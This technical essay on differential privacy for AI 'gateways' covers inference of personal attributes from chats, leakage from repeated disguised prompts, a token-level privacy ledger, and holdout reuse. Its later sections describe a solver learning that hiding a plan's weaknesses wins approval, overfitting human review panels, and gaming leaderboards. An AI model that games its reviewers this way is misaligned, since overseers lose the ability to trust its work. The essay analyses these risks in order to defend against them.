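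Voting for the same problem several times breaks the guarantee. Someone with five accounts can change a score by 5, so their limit is 0.25 per choice and 50 over 200 choices. The gateway therefore has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person, which may require information people would prefer not to give.

Voters have little to gain by misreporting their preferences, because differential privacy limits each participant's effect on the outcome, as McSherry and Talwar point out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. At ε = 0.05, one voter can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.05, and twenty voters acting together can multiply it by at most about 2.7.

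### A similar proposal for oracle AI

In an online forum discussion of AI safety, one participant suggested, for a different purpose, a differential privacy constraint on queries to a counterfactual oracle. An oracle AI only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. For example, a user could ask it what a team of researchers would write if they had to solve a problem without its help.

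The protected data in this proposal was a sample of 100 messages from the predicted world. The apparent worry was that a hostile AI might have written some of them. Readers would see only the result of a calculation that no single message could change much. This would have limited the messages' influence on readers, but not what the oracle learned about the people asking.

Another participant objected that it would rule out many desirable uses, including every question the participant had entered in a contest. The only example offered was a simple program that counts how many messages sound panicked, which did not seem very useful. The contest's outcome supports the objection. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work by reporting what people would have achieved. A reader needs the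 details of such work, much as a lone poser needs one exact problem.

In reply, the first participant proposed multiplying each result's weight by 0.99 for every step it is from a default answer. This is the exponential mechanism with ε at about 0.02. The participant conceded that it would completely scramble the messages. Even if each message were only a "yes" or a "no", a reader would see the correct one 50.25 percent of the time.

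The count of panicked messages would also be inaccurate. If the true count were 50, the reported count would be within 10 of it only about a quarter of the time, because 100 messages are too few for such a small ε. With 10,000 messages, the typical error would be about 100, or 1 percent of the total.

The reply also suggested measuring the steps by how much harm a wrong answer would do. For instance, traders could ask for future share prices and look for a strategy that would make money even if some of the forecasts were fake. But the participant saw a flaw in this too, because the market would reward whoever assumed the lowest risk of a hostile AI.

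## Repeated prompts to language models: measured leakage and a working ledger

Most people write to a language model about their own problems in their own words, often about the same few matters for months. The model can infer facts about them that they never mentioned.

### What models infer from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal attributes from text. According to *SPARC* (2026), they labelled 520 real Reddit profiles with eight attributes each and showed that the models could infer such attributes without having memorised the text in training. Anonymising the text did not stop the models.

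Later studies have moved from public posts to conversations with AI. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama-3.3-70B to remove every message in which it found users describing themselves, then asked the same model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5 percent of the history.

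These averages hide large differences between groups. The model treated technical questions as a sign of a male user and fluent English as a sign of an American. It misclassified about half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

A language model can infer personal information from even one conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 chats between a support chatbot and users with profiles from a US health survey. The simulated users were instructed to treat personal information as private, but a separate model could still recover 33 to 41 percent of a 21-item profile from one chat. Its first guess about an item was right 76.5 percent of the time. Longer chats did not leak noticeably more.

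An observer can sometimes identify a person from such facts. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 Hacker News users had posted, with direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile. But all these users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so people who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify.

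### When the assistant remembers

An assistant's memory also changes what people tell it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from a US census survey, over 80 sessions with an assistant. The assistant could see summaries of earlier sessions in only one of two versions. The system kept the summaries in both, and another model then read them all to infer the attributes. When that model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, it recovered about 66 percent of the attributes in the version with memory and 58.5 percent in the version without it.

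The extra leakage came from a feedback loop in which the assistant's mentions of an attribute led users to disclose more about it. For example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session the assistant assumes the user works shifts, the user confirms it and adds a detail, and the next summary records both. When Kaneko and colleagues removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute for ten sessions, users' later disclosures fell about twice as much as predicted from the effect on single replies.

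Refusing to discuss a topic could itself reveal information about users. In runs where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model's guesses shifted towards "uninsured", which made them more accurate for people without insurance and less accurate for people with it. Some query auditors also leaked secrets through their refusals.

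Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the answers. That level is still high, so the instruction removes only the risk that memory adds. A pilot with eight people also found that the model inferred more attributes for the first time in sessions with memory than in sessions without it.

### Sixteen questions about the same prices

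A gateway could disguise the sensitive parts of a prompt, and numbers look easier to disguise than words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this for small firms that ask a cloud model about their prices and costs, in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*. Real firms keep their costs secret, so the researchers generated 300 synthetic firms, such as bakeries and machine shops, and based typical profit margins mainly on US tax statistics.

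If a product sells for *p* and costs *c* to make, its margin is (*p* − *c*)/*p*. The observer is the company that runs the cloud model. It knows how the disguise works, has price and margin statistics for each sector, and can tell which prompts come from the same firm. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 5 percentage points of the true margin or within 10 percent of the true unit cost.

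Li and colleagues tested four disguises:

- **Shared scaling** multiplies every amount of money in a prompt by one secret number between 0.1 and 10.
- **Per-field scaling** uses a separate secret number for each amount.
- **Order-preserving substitution** replaces the numbers with random ones in the same order, so that larger numbers stay larger.
- **Random noise** replaces each amount with a random one, favouring values close to the original. This version uses the released code of a tool called Preempt.

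One of the firms pays $90.01 for a jacket and sells it for $104.03. Shared scaling turned these figures into $169.13 and $195.47. Both pairs give a margin of 13.5 percent, so shared scaling hides the price but immediately reveals the margin.

The researchers then had 60 firms ask 16 questions each, with a new secret for every question. The table shows how often the observer's estimates for one product were correct.

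| Disguise | Margin, 1 prompt | Margin, 16 prompts | Unit cost, 1 prompt | Unit cost, 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Per-field scaling | 17.8% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Order-preserving substitution | 25.0% | 59.4% | 20.6% | 26.7% |

Guessing from sector statistics alone gets 20 percent of margins and 15 percent of unit costs right. Per-field scaling and order-preserving substitution therefore seem to protect margins quite well after one prompt, but clearly not after 16. Random noise with ε = 2 for each amount also failed, as the share of correct margins rose from 18.9 to 51.1 percent.

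### Why fresh disguises leak more than a reused one

Each new secret gives the observer another independent view of the same number, although using a new one each time looks safer because no two prompts share a key.

Suppose the true price is $100 and the observer sees $200. The secret multiplier is between 0.1 and 10, so the price must be between $20 and $2,000. The next prompt shows $50, which puts the price between $5 and $500, and a third shows $600, which puts it between $60 and $6,000. Only prices from $60 to $500 fit all three.

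Li and colleagues calculated how quickly this range shrinks if the multipliers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. After *n* prompts, the expected width of the range for the logarithm of the price is

2 ln(10/0.1)/(*n* + 1).

With one prompt, the highest possible price is 100 times the lowest (a natural-log ratio of 4.61), but with 16 prompts it is only about 1.7 times the lowest (0.54). The observer can then use the sector statistics to choose a likely price within the range.

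If the firm reuses its first multiplier, the observer sees $200 every time and the range stays at $20 to $2,000. Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a firm's figures do not change, it decides in advance which figures each prompt will contain, and the disguise treats each figure the same way whatever else is in the prompt. If the firm also reuses one secret, anyone could produce the numbers in every prompt from a single disguised copy of its figures. By the post-processing property, the whole series reveals no more than that copy. The copy may still reveal a lot, as it does when scaling every figure by the same multiplier exposes every margin.

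The attack behind the table cannot fairly compare fresh and reused secrets for order-preserving substitution. It uses only one product's price and cost, which never change under a reused secret, so it would make reuse look safe even if the other products in the prompts leaked information. Li and colleagues therefore used an attack that uses all the products together. Between the first prompt and the sixteenth, the share of correct margins rose by 30.0 percentage points with fresh secrets and by 0.6 points with one reused secret, a gap of 29.4 points (95 percent confidence interval, 18.3 to 40.6).

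Another attack, designed for reused secrets, gained 5.6 points, and the true gain could be as high as about 14. Reused secrets may therefore leak something, but much less than fresh ones.

The leak comes from how the disguise stretches the number line, not from preserving the order of the numbers. The version that Li and colleagues tested divides a fixed public number line into 64 intervals and stretches them at random. The position of a disguised price therefore depends partly on the size of the real one, and each new stretch gives an observer another imprecise estimate of it. A disguise that depended only on the order of the numbers would reveal only that order, however many prompts the observer saw.

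### Keeping one noisy report

Designers of systems that collect statistics from people's devices faced the same problem years earlier. If a device adds new noise each time it reports an unchanged value, an observer can remove most of the noise by averaging the reports. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes this attack on AI agents and prevents it by returning the same noisy value every time.

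*RAPPOR* (2014) describes a data-collection system in which a device applies randomised response to the true answer once, stores the result permanently, and randomises that stored answer again for each report. Someone who averages many reports can recover the stored answer, but that answer may be false. The coin-flip survey from the previous section has an ε of ln 3. If a device randomises the true answer that way once and reuses the result, the guarantee stays at ln 3 however many reports it sends.

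The second round of noise is also meant to keep an observer from recognising a device by its report, which would be possible if the device always sent exactly the same one.

The system's designers warn that storing an answer is fully effective only if the true value never changes, or if its changes are unrelated to each other. A person's age changes predictably, so randomising each new age separately would again give the observer several randomised answers about the same fact. Li and colleagues found that most of the leakage from fresh secrets persisted when firms' prices and costs varied by up to 5 percent between prompts, but they did not test reuse under those conditions.

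A gateway could store one noisy figure for a poser's rent and use it in every problem. It should also calculate the yearly rent from the noisy monthly figure, because the privacy losses add up if each figure gets its own noise. The drawback is that errors become permanent. If the stored figure is 20 percent too high, every budget the solver writes will overstate the rent.

### How much the synthetic firms can show

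The 59.4 percent figure is not an estimate for real companies, because Li and colleagues had to invent the firms' prices, how much those prices varied and how closely they followed clues in the text. The observer also has unusually good information, since it knows each product's type and which disguised number refers to which product, and every prompt includes the product the observer is trying to expose.

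The direction of the result is more reliable. Most of the gains from linking prompts remained when the researchers generated new firms, changed how prices and margins varied, or gave the observer statistics from a differently designed population. The main exception was the strongest noise setting, ε = 0.5 per amount, where the gain in correct margins was sometimes too small to distinguish from zero.

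The researchers could not find the original code for the order-preserving disguise, so they built their own version from the published idea. Versions with more regular random stretching leaked more, and some leaked heavily after a single prompt.

The study probably understates what an observer could learn from the text of prompts. Reading the text with a language model raised the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the synthetic prompts contained only weak clues, such as the city and whether the firm was a premium or discount seller. The models used to read them were also fairly small. The studies of ChatGPT histories and mental health chats suggest that real prompts contain much more.

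### A leak that the answer does not show

Noise is the only disguise with a privacy budget, so the others give the firm no limit at which to stop. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ADLER that keeps a running account. A small model on the user's device reads a private document and works with a larger model in the cloud, which receives only what the user has approved. The cloud model is the solver here, and the program on the device is the gateway.

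Some systems combine two models in this way through **speculative decoding**. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. This saves time, but it can reveal private information that never appears in the answer.

Suppose a user asks whether they can transfer $5,000, and the small model can read their bank statement. It drafts a reply saying that their balance of $12,480 is enough. The cloud model has seen only the question, so it rejects the draft and replies that the answer depends on the balance. The user sees a harmless reply, but the cloud model has already received the balance in the draft.

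Yuan and colleagues tested this by hiding random six-digit codes in documents and asking for the code in 48 sessions. With speculative decoding, the code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 sessions the rejected drafts contained all six digits, so checking only the answers would have missed these leaks.

### How ADLER writes an answer

ADLER prevents this by reversing the roles, so that the cloud model drafts and the device decides:

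1. The device sends the cloud model the **public view**, which might be the question alone or a document with the numbers removed.
2. The cloud model drafts up to eight tokens. For each position, it also returns the probabilities of its 64 most likely tokens.
3. The device turns these probabilities into a **public reference**, which is the distribution it would use if it ignored the private text.
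4. The device adjusts the reference in the light of the private text and picks a token at random from the adjusted distribution.
5. As long as its choices match the draft, the device continues. At the first difference, or at the end of the draft, it sends the cloud model the answer so far and asks for more.

The cloud model therefore receives only the public view and, at each step, the answer so far. It can tell which of its tokens the device rejected, but the finished answer would show that anyway. It receives nothing else that depends on the private text, so the privacy mechanism acts before the information reaches the solver. This holds even if the cloud model sends misleading drafts or probabilities.

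To make the adjustment in step 4, the local model calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the private text and once with only the public view. For mathematics problems, a token's score *s* is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the two, within fixed limits. If the public reference gives the token a probability *r*, the device gives it a weight of

*r* × *e*^(λ*s*).

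It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. At λ = 0 the private text has no influence, and at λ = 1 it has full influence.

### The ledger

The device charges each token for how far the adjusted distribution differs from the public reference. If *μ* is the adjusted probability of a token and *r* its reference probability, the charge for that position is

the sum of *μ* ln(*μ*/*r*) over all possible tokens.

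This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured here in **nats** (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a number is hidden from the cloud model, which gives the correct value a probability of 1 percent, and the private text raises that to 90 percent, the charge is about 3.8 nats. For an ordinary word raised from 50 to 60 percent, the charge is only 0.02 nats.

The user sets a budget of β nats for each answer. For each token, the device uses the largest λ that the remaining budget allows, then subtracts the charge from the budget. Once the budget is used up, the device generates the rest of the answer from the public reference. This works like the privacy filters described earlier, except that the device continues the answer without private information instead of stopping.

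The logarithm of a whole answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The average divergence of the whole answer from the reference is therefore the average total charge, which cannot exceed β. From this, Yuan and colleagues prove that

*I*(*X*; *T* | *V*) ≤ β,

where *X* is the private text, *T* is everything the cloud model receives and *V* is the public view. The mutual information on the left measures how much the transcript reveals about the private text to someone who already knows the public view.

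The budget also limits the chance of guessing a secret. A random six-digit code contains ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats of information. With β = 4, the cloud model has at most a 34 percent chance of guessing it. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand would require a β of about 0.006, and the private text could then have almost no influence on the answer.

Budgets add up across answers, so *n* answers about the same document have a total limit of *n*β. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document. After four answers at 4 nats each, the total is 16 nats, and the guarantee no longer rules out disclosure of the whole code to the cloud model.

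### What the budget buys

Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on 300 school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They replaced every number in the version sent to the cloud model with a placeholder, so the model could work out the method but not the result. The cloud model had 7 billion parameters, and the local models had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. The table shows the share of correct answers, accepting any common answer format.

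| Method | With the 0.5-billion model | With the 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Local model alone | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ADLER, 16 nats per answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Program written by the cloud model, run locally | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ADLER, no limit | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Without a limit, ADLER doubles the accuracy of the smaller local model and comes close to the accuracy the user would get by uploading everything. But the average charge is 72 nats per answer with the smaller model and 52 with the larger one. 72 nats is about 104 bits, over three times the 33 bits needed to identify a person. But the charge is an upper bound, and the numbers in a school problem don't identify anyone.

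A budget of 16 nats removes almost all of the benefit. The user would do much better with the local model alone, because once ADLER uses up the budget, it finishes the answer from a reference that has no access to the numbers. In tests with the smaller model under stricter marking, accuracy was 6 percent with 32 nats, 49 percent with 64 and 75 percent without a limit.

The program in the fourth row uses none of the privacy budget, because the cloud model writes a short program for the problem with its numbers hidden, and the device runs it on the real numbers without sending back the result. This is the approach suggested earlier for household budgets. For problems of this kind, the gain from 0.69 to 0.83 uses 72 nats of the user's privacy budget per problem.

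A small budget lowered scores less on questions about private documents, where the answers are short. On one set of questions, when the cloud model saw only the question, ADLER scored 0.158 without a limit and 0.157 with a limit of 16 nats, compared with 0.097 for the cloud model alone. Uploading the documents would have raised the score to 0.354, so ADLER's gain was small even without a limit, and the limit could not reduce it by much.

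In the test with hidden codes, ADLER sent codes to the cloud only as part of an answer. Without a limit, this happened in 46 of the 48 sessions that asked for the code. With budgets of 4 and 16 nats, the code never appeared. At 16 nats this is only an observation, because the guarantee allows the code to leak.

### Why β is not ε

Setting β = 4 gives a different guarantee from setting ε = 4, although differential privacy also measures its losses with logarithms of probability ratios. With δ = 0, ε limits the ratio for every possible output, while β limits an average, which can stay low even when a rare output causes a serious leak.

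Suppose the public reference gives a secret word a probability of one in a billion, and the private text raises this to one in a thousand. The charge is only about 0.013 nats, because the word will probably not appear. But the word is a million times as likely as it was under the reference, and when δ = 0, allowing a ratio that large requires an ε of at least 13.8.

Differential privacy compares two versions of the data, while ADLER compares the real answer with one written without the private text. Yuan and colleagues use ADLER's comparison to derive a weak limit for two versions. The probability of any event can differ between two private texts by at most √(2β). At β = 0.5 this limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules out an observer telling the two texts apart with certainty. Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the difference cannot exceed about 0.46. A stricter version of the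 ledger would limit rare leaks better but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

ADLER also deducts nothing from the privacy budget for the public view. In the mathematics tests, the cloud model received every word of each problem, but only the numbers counted towards it. A poser who hides all the figures in a household budget may still mention clinic visits, debts or a divorce. Zaman and Garimella's results show how much a model can infer from text after someone has removed the obvious personal details, and the ledger would record none of those inferences.

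## What the solver can still learn about people in general

A gateway that counted every release correctly against the privacy budget would still let the solver learn a great deal about people as a group. Differential privacy is designed to allow this. In slides on their guidelines for NIST, Near and Darais include revealing useful information about the population in their definition of a privacy-preserving analysis. A **population-level fact** is a regularity about people in general that an observer would learn whether or not any one person took part.

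### Why a useful release cannot prevent every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter goal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that a useful database cannot achieve this in general.

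An example about height illustrates the proof. Suppose exact heights are private, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it reveals her exact height. This works even if she is not in the database.

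The general argument uses the database's useful answers as an encryption key. Let *y* be a secret about someone, written as a string of bits. A person who knows the data converts the answers that the database will publish into a random-looking string *r* of the same length, then gives the attacker a hint made by flipping each bit of *y* where *r* has a 1. If the secret is 1011 and *r* is 0110, the hint is 1101. Without the published answers, the hint fits all 16 possible secrets about equally well. With them, the attacker can compute *r* and flip the same bits back to recover *y*.

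Adding noise to the answers does not defeat the argument. Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes, so the attacker can recover the same *r* from slightly wrong answers. The proof works only if the answers are hard to guess in advance, since otherwise the key would be guessable too.

Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is arguably contrived, because someone has to prepare the hint from the data. But they argue that the obstacle arises because a database has to be useful. With an encrypted message, the recipient has a key that an eavesdropper lacks, whereas a useful database has to give information to every reader, including the attacker. Differential privacy therefore promises only that a person's own data will make little difference to what leaks.

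### What other people's data reveal about one person

Alice, the smoker whose insurer raised her premiums after reading a study, would have paid more whether or not she took part in it. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) argues that to call an inference like the insurer's a breach of privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

They were answering a working paper on the 2020 census in which Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Predictions based on the Census Bureau's noisy trial data were as accurate as those based on the 2010 data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy.

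Bun and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. The prediction depends on how surnames, places and ethnicity are correlated in the population, and the noise was supposed to preserve that pattern. If a woman moves across the country or changes her name, the prediction changes, though she is the same person. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* similarly argues that if privacy loss were measured by how much a reader's beliefs change after a release, the discovery that smoking causes cancer would violate every smoker's privacy.

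This is a sound defence of the definition, but it is little comfort to a voter whose race a stranger has guessed correctly. A solver could likewise learn a pattern from 10,000 people and apply it to the next poser, whose own privacy budget is still unused.

### Ten thousand posers and a habit of judgement

Suppose a gateway gives the solver the share of 10,000 posers who have some trait. One poser can change the share by at most 1/10,000, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. If 30 percent of all people have the trait, the share in a random sample of 10,000 will typically differ from that figure by about 0.46 percentage points even without the noise, so the noise barely reduces the accuracy of the solver's estimate for people in general.

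With δ = 10⁻⁶ and normally distributed noise, the gateway can release 1,000 such shares within a total ε of 1, each with a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points.

The trait might be a habit of judgement. In a hypothetical experiment, the gateway shows half the posers a plan that states its own weaknesses and shows the other half the same plan without them. The plan is approved by 50 percent of the first group and 56 percent of the second. At ε = 1, the noise in each share has a scale of only 0.02 percentage points. The solver learns that leaving out the weaknesses raises approval, but it learns almost nothing about any one poser.

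Kumar and Garrabrant worry about this kind of knowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models*. What people approve of and which mistakes they make can both be facts about a population. Adding posers makes the problem worse. The noise in each share shrinks in proportion to their number, so the solver learns about people in general more accurately even though each person's protection stays the same.

### How many bits the budget lets through

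The solver can learn only a limited amount from everyone together. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) measures this limit with **max-information**, the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output can raise the probability of any dataset. Mutual information is an average, so it can never be larger than max-information.

When δ = 0, it follows from group privacy that the max-information about *n* people is at most

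*n*ε nats,

whether the people are independent of each other or not.

For 10,000 people at ε = 1, this is 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits. That is enough for 1,800 characters of plain text, about a page, which could describe quite a few human weaknesses.

The limit is very loose. If every count from 0 to 10,000 were equally likely beforehand, one noisy count at ε = 1 would provide about 11 bits. Even if each of the 10,000 people had a random secret bit and sent it by randomised response, the solver would receive only about 1,600 bits. Dwork and colleagues prove a tighter limit for people drawn independently from one population. Apart from a small probability β, the max-information is at most

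ε²*n*/2 + ε√(*n* ln(2/β)/2) nats.

The table compares the two limits for 10,000 people, with β at one in a million.

| ε | Limit for any data | Limit for independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,427 bits | 7,602 bits |
| 0.1 | 1,443 bits | 111 bits |
| 0.01 | 144 bits | 4.6 bits |

A small ε therefore severely limits the total number of bits the solver can learn about people. But the number of bits is a poor measure of danger, since the solver can learn from a single bit whether people prefer the plan whose weak points are hidden.

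### When people's data are linked

People's data are rarely independent. *Pufferfish*, by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, presents a framework in which operators write their own definition of privacy, partly to account for this dependence. The abstract of a related paper, *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy*, reports a proof that differential privacy assumes independence between records. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's comparison of the cases with and without one person's data avoids that assumption, but only because it leaves out whatever other people's data reveal about that person.

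A Pufferfish definition has three parts, which *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out:

- a list of secrets, such as "Ann has the flu" and "Ann does not have the flu";
- the pairs of secrets that an observer should be unable to tell apart;
- a set of beliefs that an observer might hold about how the data arose, including how people's data are linked.

For every such belief θ, every listed pair *s* and *s*′, and every output *w*, the definition requires

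Pr[*M*(*X*) = *w* | *s*, θ] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*) = *w* | *s*′, θ] + δ.

Here both the dataset *X* and the noise are random. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) points out that when δ = 0, an observer's odds on one secret against the other can rise by a factor of at most *e*^ε.

In the household where either all four flatmates have the flu or none do, Ann's diagnosis changes the count by 4. To satisfy the Pufferfish definition for that belief, the count needs noise of scale 4/ε, four times the usual amount.

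The same calculation gives the amount of noise needed to hide a fact about everyone, such as whether 40 or 60 percent of people would approve the plan that hides its weak points. Among 10,000 posers, the two cases differ by about 2,000 approvals. To hide that difference at ε = 1, the noise needs a scale of about 2,000 people, or 20 percentage points. To allow for the belief that all 10,000 posers are alike, the noise in the share would need a scale of 1, the whole range from nobody to everybody, and no statistic of this kind would be useful. Dwork and Naor expect protection to fade as groups grow, because the purpose of a statistical database is to publish facts about large groups.

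Operators could use Pufferfish to hide only the dangerous facts, since Kifer and Machanavajjhala intend it for experts who want a privacy definition fitted to their own field. But the operators would have to list those facts in advance and add noise to every release that depends on them. Many of those facts are also useful. For example, a solver that writes safety instructions needs to know which wording people misread, which is a fact about how people err. The guarantee also covers only the beliefs that the operators list for the solver, and nobody can confidently list what a capable solver believes about how people resemble one another.

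### What the solver already believes

Every limit based on ε restricts how far a release can move the solver from its starting beliefs. If a solver is 90 percent sure, from training on human text, that people prefer confident answers, it will still be 90 percent sure after a release with ε = 0. The language model that Zaman and Garimella tested inferred people's countries from patterns it had already learned.

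Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. They also think designers should probably decide early whether a system will model people at all. A budget for posers would matter more in a system trained in a virtual world, because the posers' problems and feedback might be its main source of information about people. A solver built on an ordinary language model has already learned about human psychology from its training text.

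### A hidden test set that lasts

Protecting individual records does, however, limit one kind of overfitting that looks very much like learning to please an examiner.

Analysts who build a predictive model usually set aside some records, called a **holdout set**, to test it. The first test is fair, but if they change the model in response to the result and test it again, the model starts to fit chance patterns in those records.

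Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with random data. They simulated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label of 1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. No model can predict a coin toss more than 50 percent of the time. But their simulated analyst kept the attributes that happened to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them, and the resulting model scored over 63 percent on the holdout set.

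Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as how often a model is right.
2. The program compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set.
3. If the gap is below a noisy threshold, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
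4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout average with Laplace noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

This is the sparse vector technique applied to overfitting. On the random data, with a threshold of 0.04, the analyst's models no longer overfitted the holdout set and the reported accuracy was roughly right. In another simulation, where 20 of the attributes helped predict the label, the analyst still found a good model.

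The method works because no single holdout record has much effect on the transcript, so an analyst who sees only the transcript cannot fit a model closely to those records. Suppose the *n* holdout records are independent and the whole interaction satisfies differential privacy with ε = τ and δ = 0. The chance that the analyst ends up with a measure whose holdout average exceeds its true average by τ or more is then at most

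3*e*^(−τ²*n*).

With 10,000 records and τ = 0.05, that is about 4 in 100 billion, however cleverly the analyst chose the questions.

### Human reviewers as a test set

A gateway could treat human review the same way. Suppose a solver designs transit systems and two panels of people, a practice panel and a hidden panel, vote on each design. The solver sees only the practice panel's individual votes. The gateway reports whether the two panels' approval rates roughly agree, using a threshold with noise added. If they disagree, it also reports the hidden panel's approval rate, again with noise. It has to withhold the hidden panel's written comments, because a raw comment would bypass the budget.

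Max-information measures how independent this audit stays. Suppose a design that most people would reject has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past a randomly chosen panel. If the solver has at most *k* bits of max-information about the panel, it can raise that chance by a factor of at most 2^*k*. For 10,000 independent reviewers at ε = 0.01, the tighter limit of 4.6 bits keeps the chance below about 25 in a million. At ε = 1, the limit is 7,602 bits, which is too high to guarantee anything.

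Kumar and Garrabrant express the loss of independence as mutual information, which is too weak for this purpose because, as Dwork and colleagues show, rare failures can become much more likely even when mutual information is low. One bit of mutual information could raise the chance of a failure from one in a million to about 2.5 percent, while one bit of max-information could at most double it to two in a million.

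The gateway can also protect the panel without adding noise, by limiting what it reports. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can come out in only 1,024 ways, so if the solver sees nothing else about the panel, a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most about one in a thousand.

But these protections only guard against designs that happen to suit one panel. If 70 percent of people would approve a bad design because its flaws are hard to see, about 70 percent of a fresh panel will approve it too, and the gateway will correctly report that figure. Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly worried about errors that people share, and a larger or better-protected panel does not correct those.

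A hidden test set is more useful when it measures something other than approval. Engineers could simulate traffic in a set of hidden cities and score each design by travel times. A model of human taste would not help the solver pass, and the noise would keep it from fitting its designs to those particular cities. People would still decide which measurements matter.

Careful reviewers are also scarce. With 30 experts at ε = 0.05, the noise in the approval rate has a scale of 67 percentage points.

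### How many reviews a panel can survive

The proven guarantee for Thresholdout requires a very large holdout set. To keep 1,000 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence, the simplest version of the theorem needs about 1.7 million records for each disagreement the budget allows. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulations worked with far fewer records but did not include an opponent trying to defeat the method.

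No method can protect a panel from unlimited questioning. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient program with *n* records can accurately answer more than about *n*² adaptive questions about the population. In their attack, the analyst uses the answers to reconstruct the records and then asks a question for which those records are unrepresentative. Differentially private programs can already answer nearly *n*² questions, so requiring privacy barely reduces the number of arbitrary questions an efficient program can answer. When each record has on the order of *n*² attributes, even unlimited computing power does not raise the limit.

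For 10,000 reviewers, *n*² is 100 million questions, ignoring constants. No committee would ask that many, but an automated training run might test that many candidate designs. The attack also requires the analyst to know the true distribution of the population. A solver with a good general model of people comes closer to knowing it than most statisticians do.

Detailed feedback uses up a test set faster. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that rank AI models. If a leaderboard tracks only the best overall score so far, the number of test questions it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. If users may weight several criteria as they like, the number needed rises to about √*k* once there are on the order of log *k* criteria. Revealing only which entry is roughly the best, without its score, does not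 avoid this increase.

They also attacked four real benchmarks with entries that sent each question to one of two language models at random, then combined the entries that had scored well. When the leaderboard showed scores by task for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the final entry falsely took first place in 95 percent of trials on average. When the leaderboard showed only new record overall scores, this happened in 49 percent of trials. The final entry never came first on fresh questions. Reviewers would probably score a transit plan separately on cost, safety and travel time, and a gateway that relayed all those scores would give the solver the more detailed kind of feedback.

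Ordinary reuse has often been less harmful. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, and they leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. But competitors do not usually try to exploit the leaderboard, while a solver that searches for whatever wins approval may behave more like the attacker.

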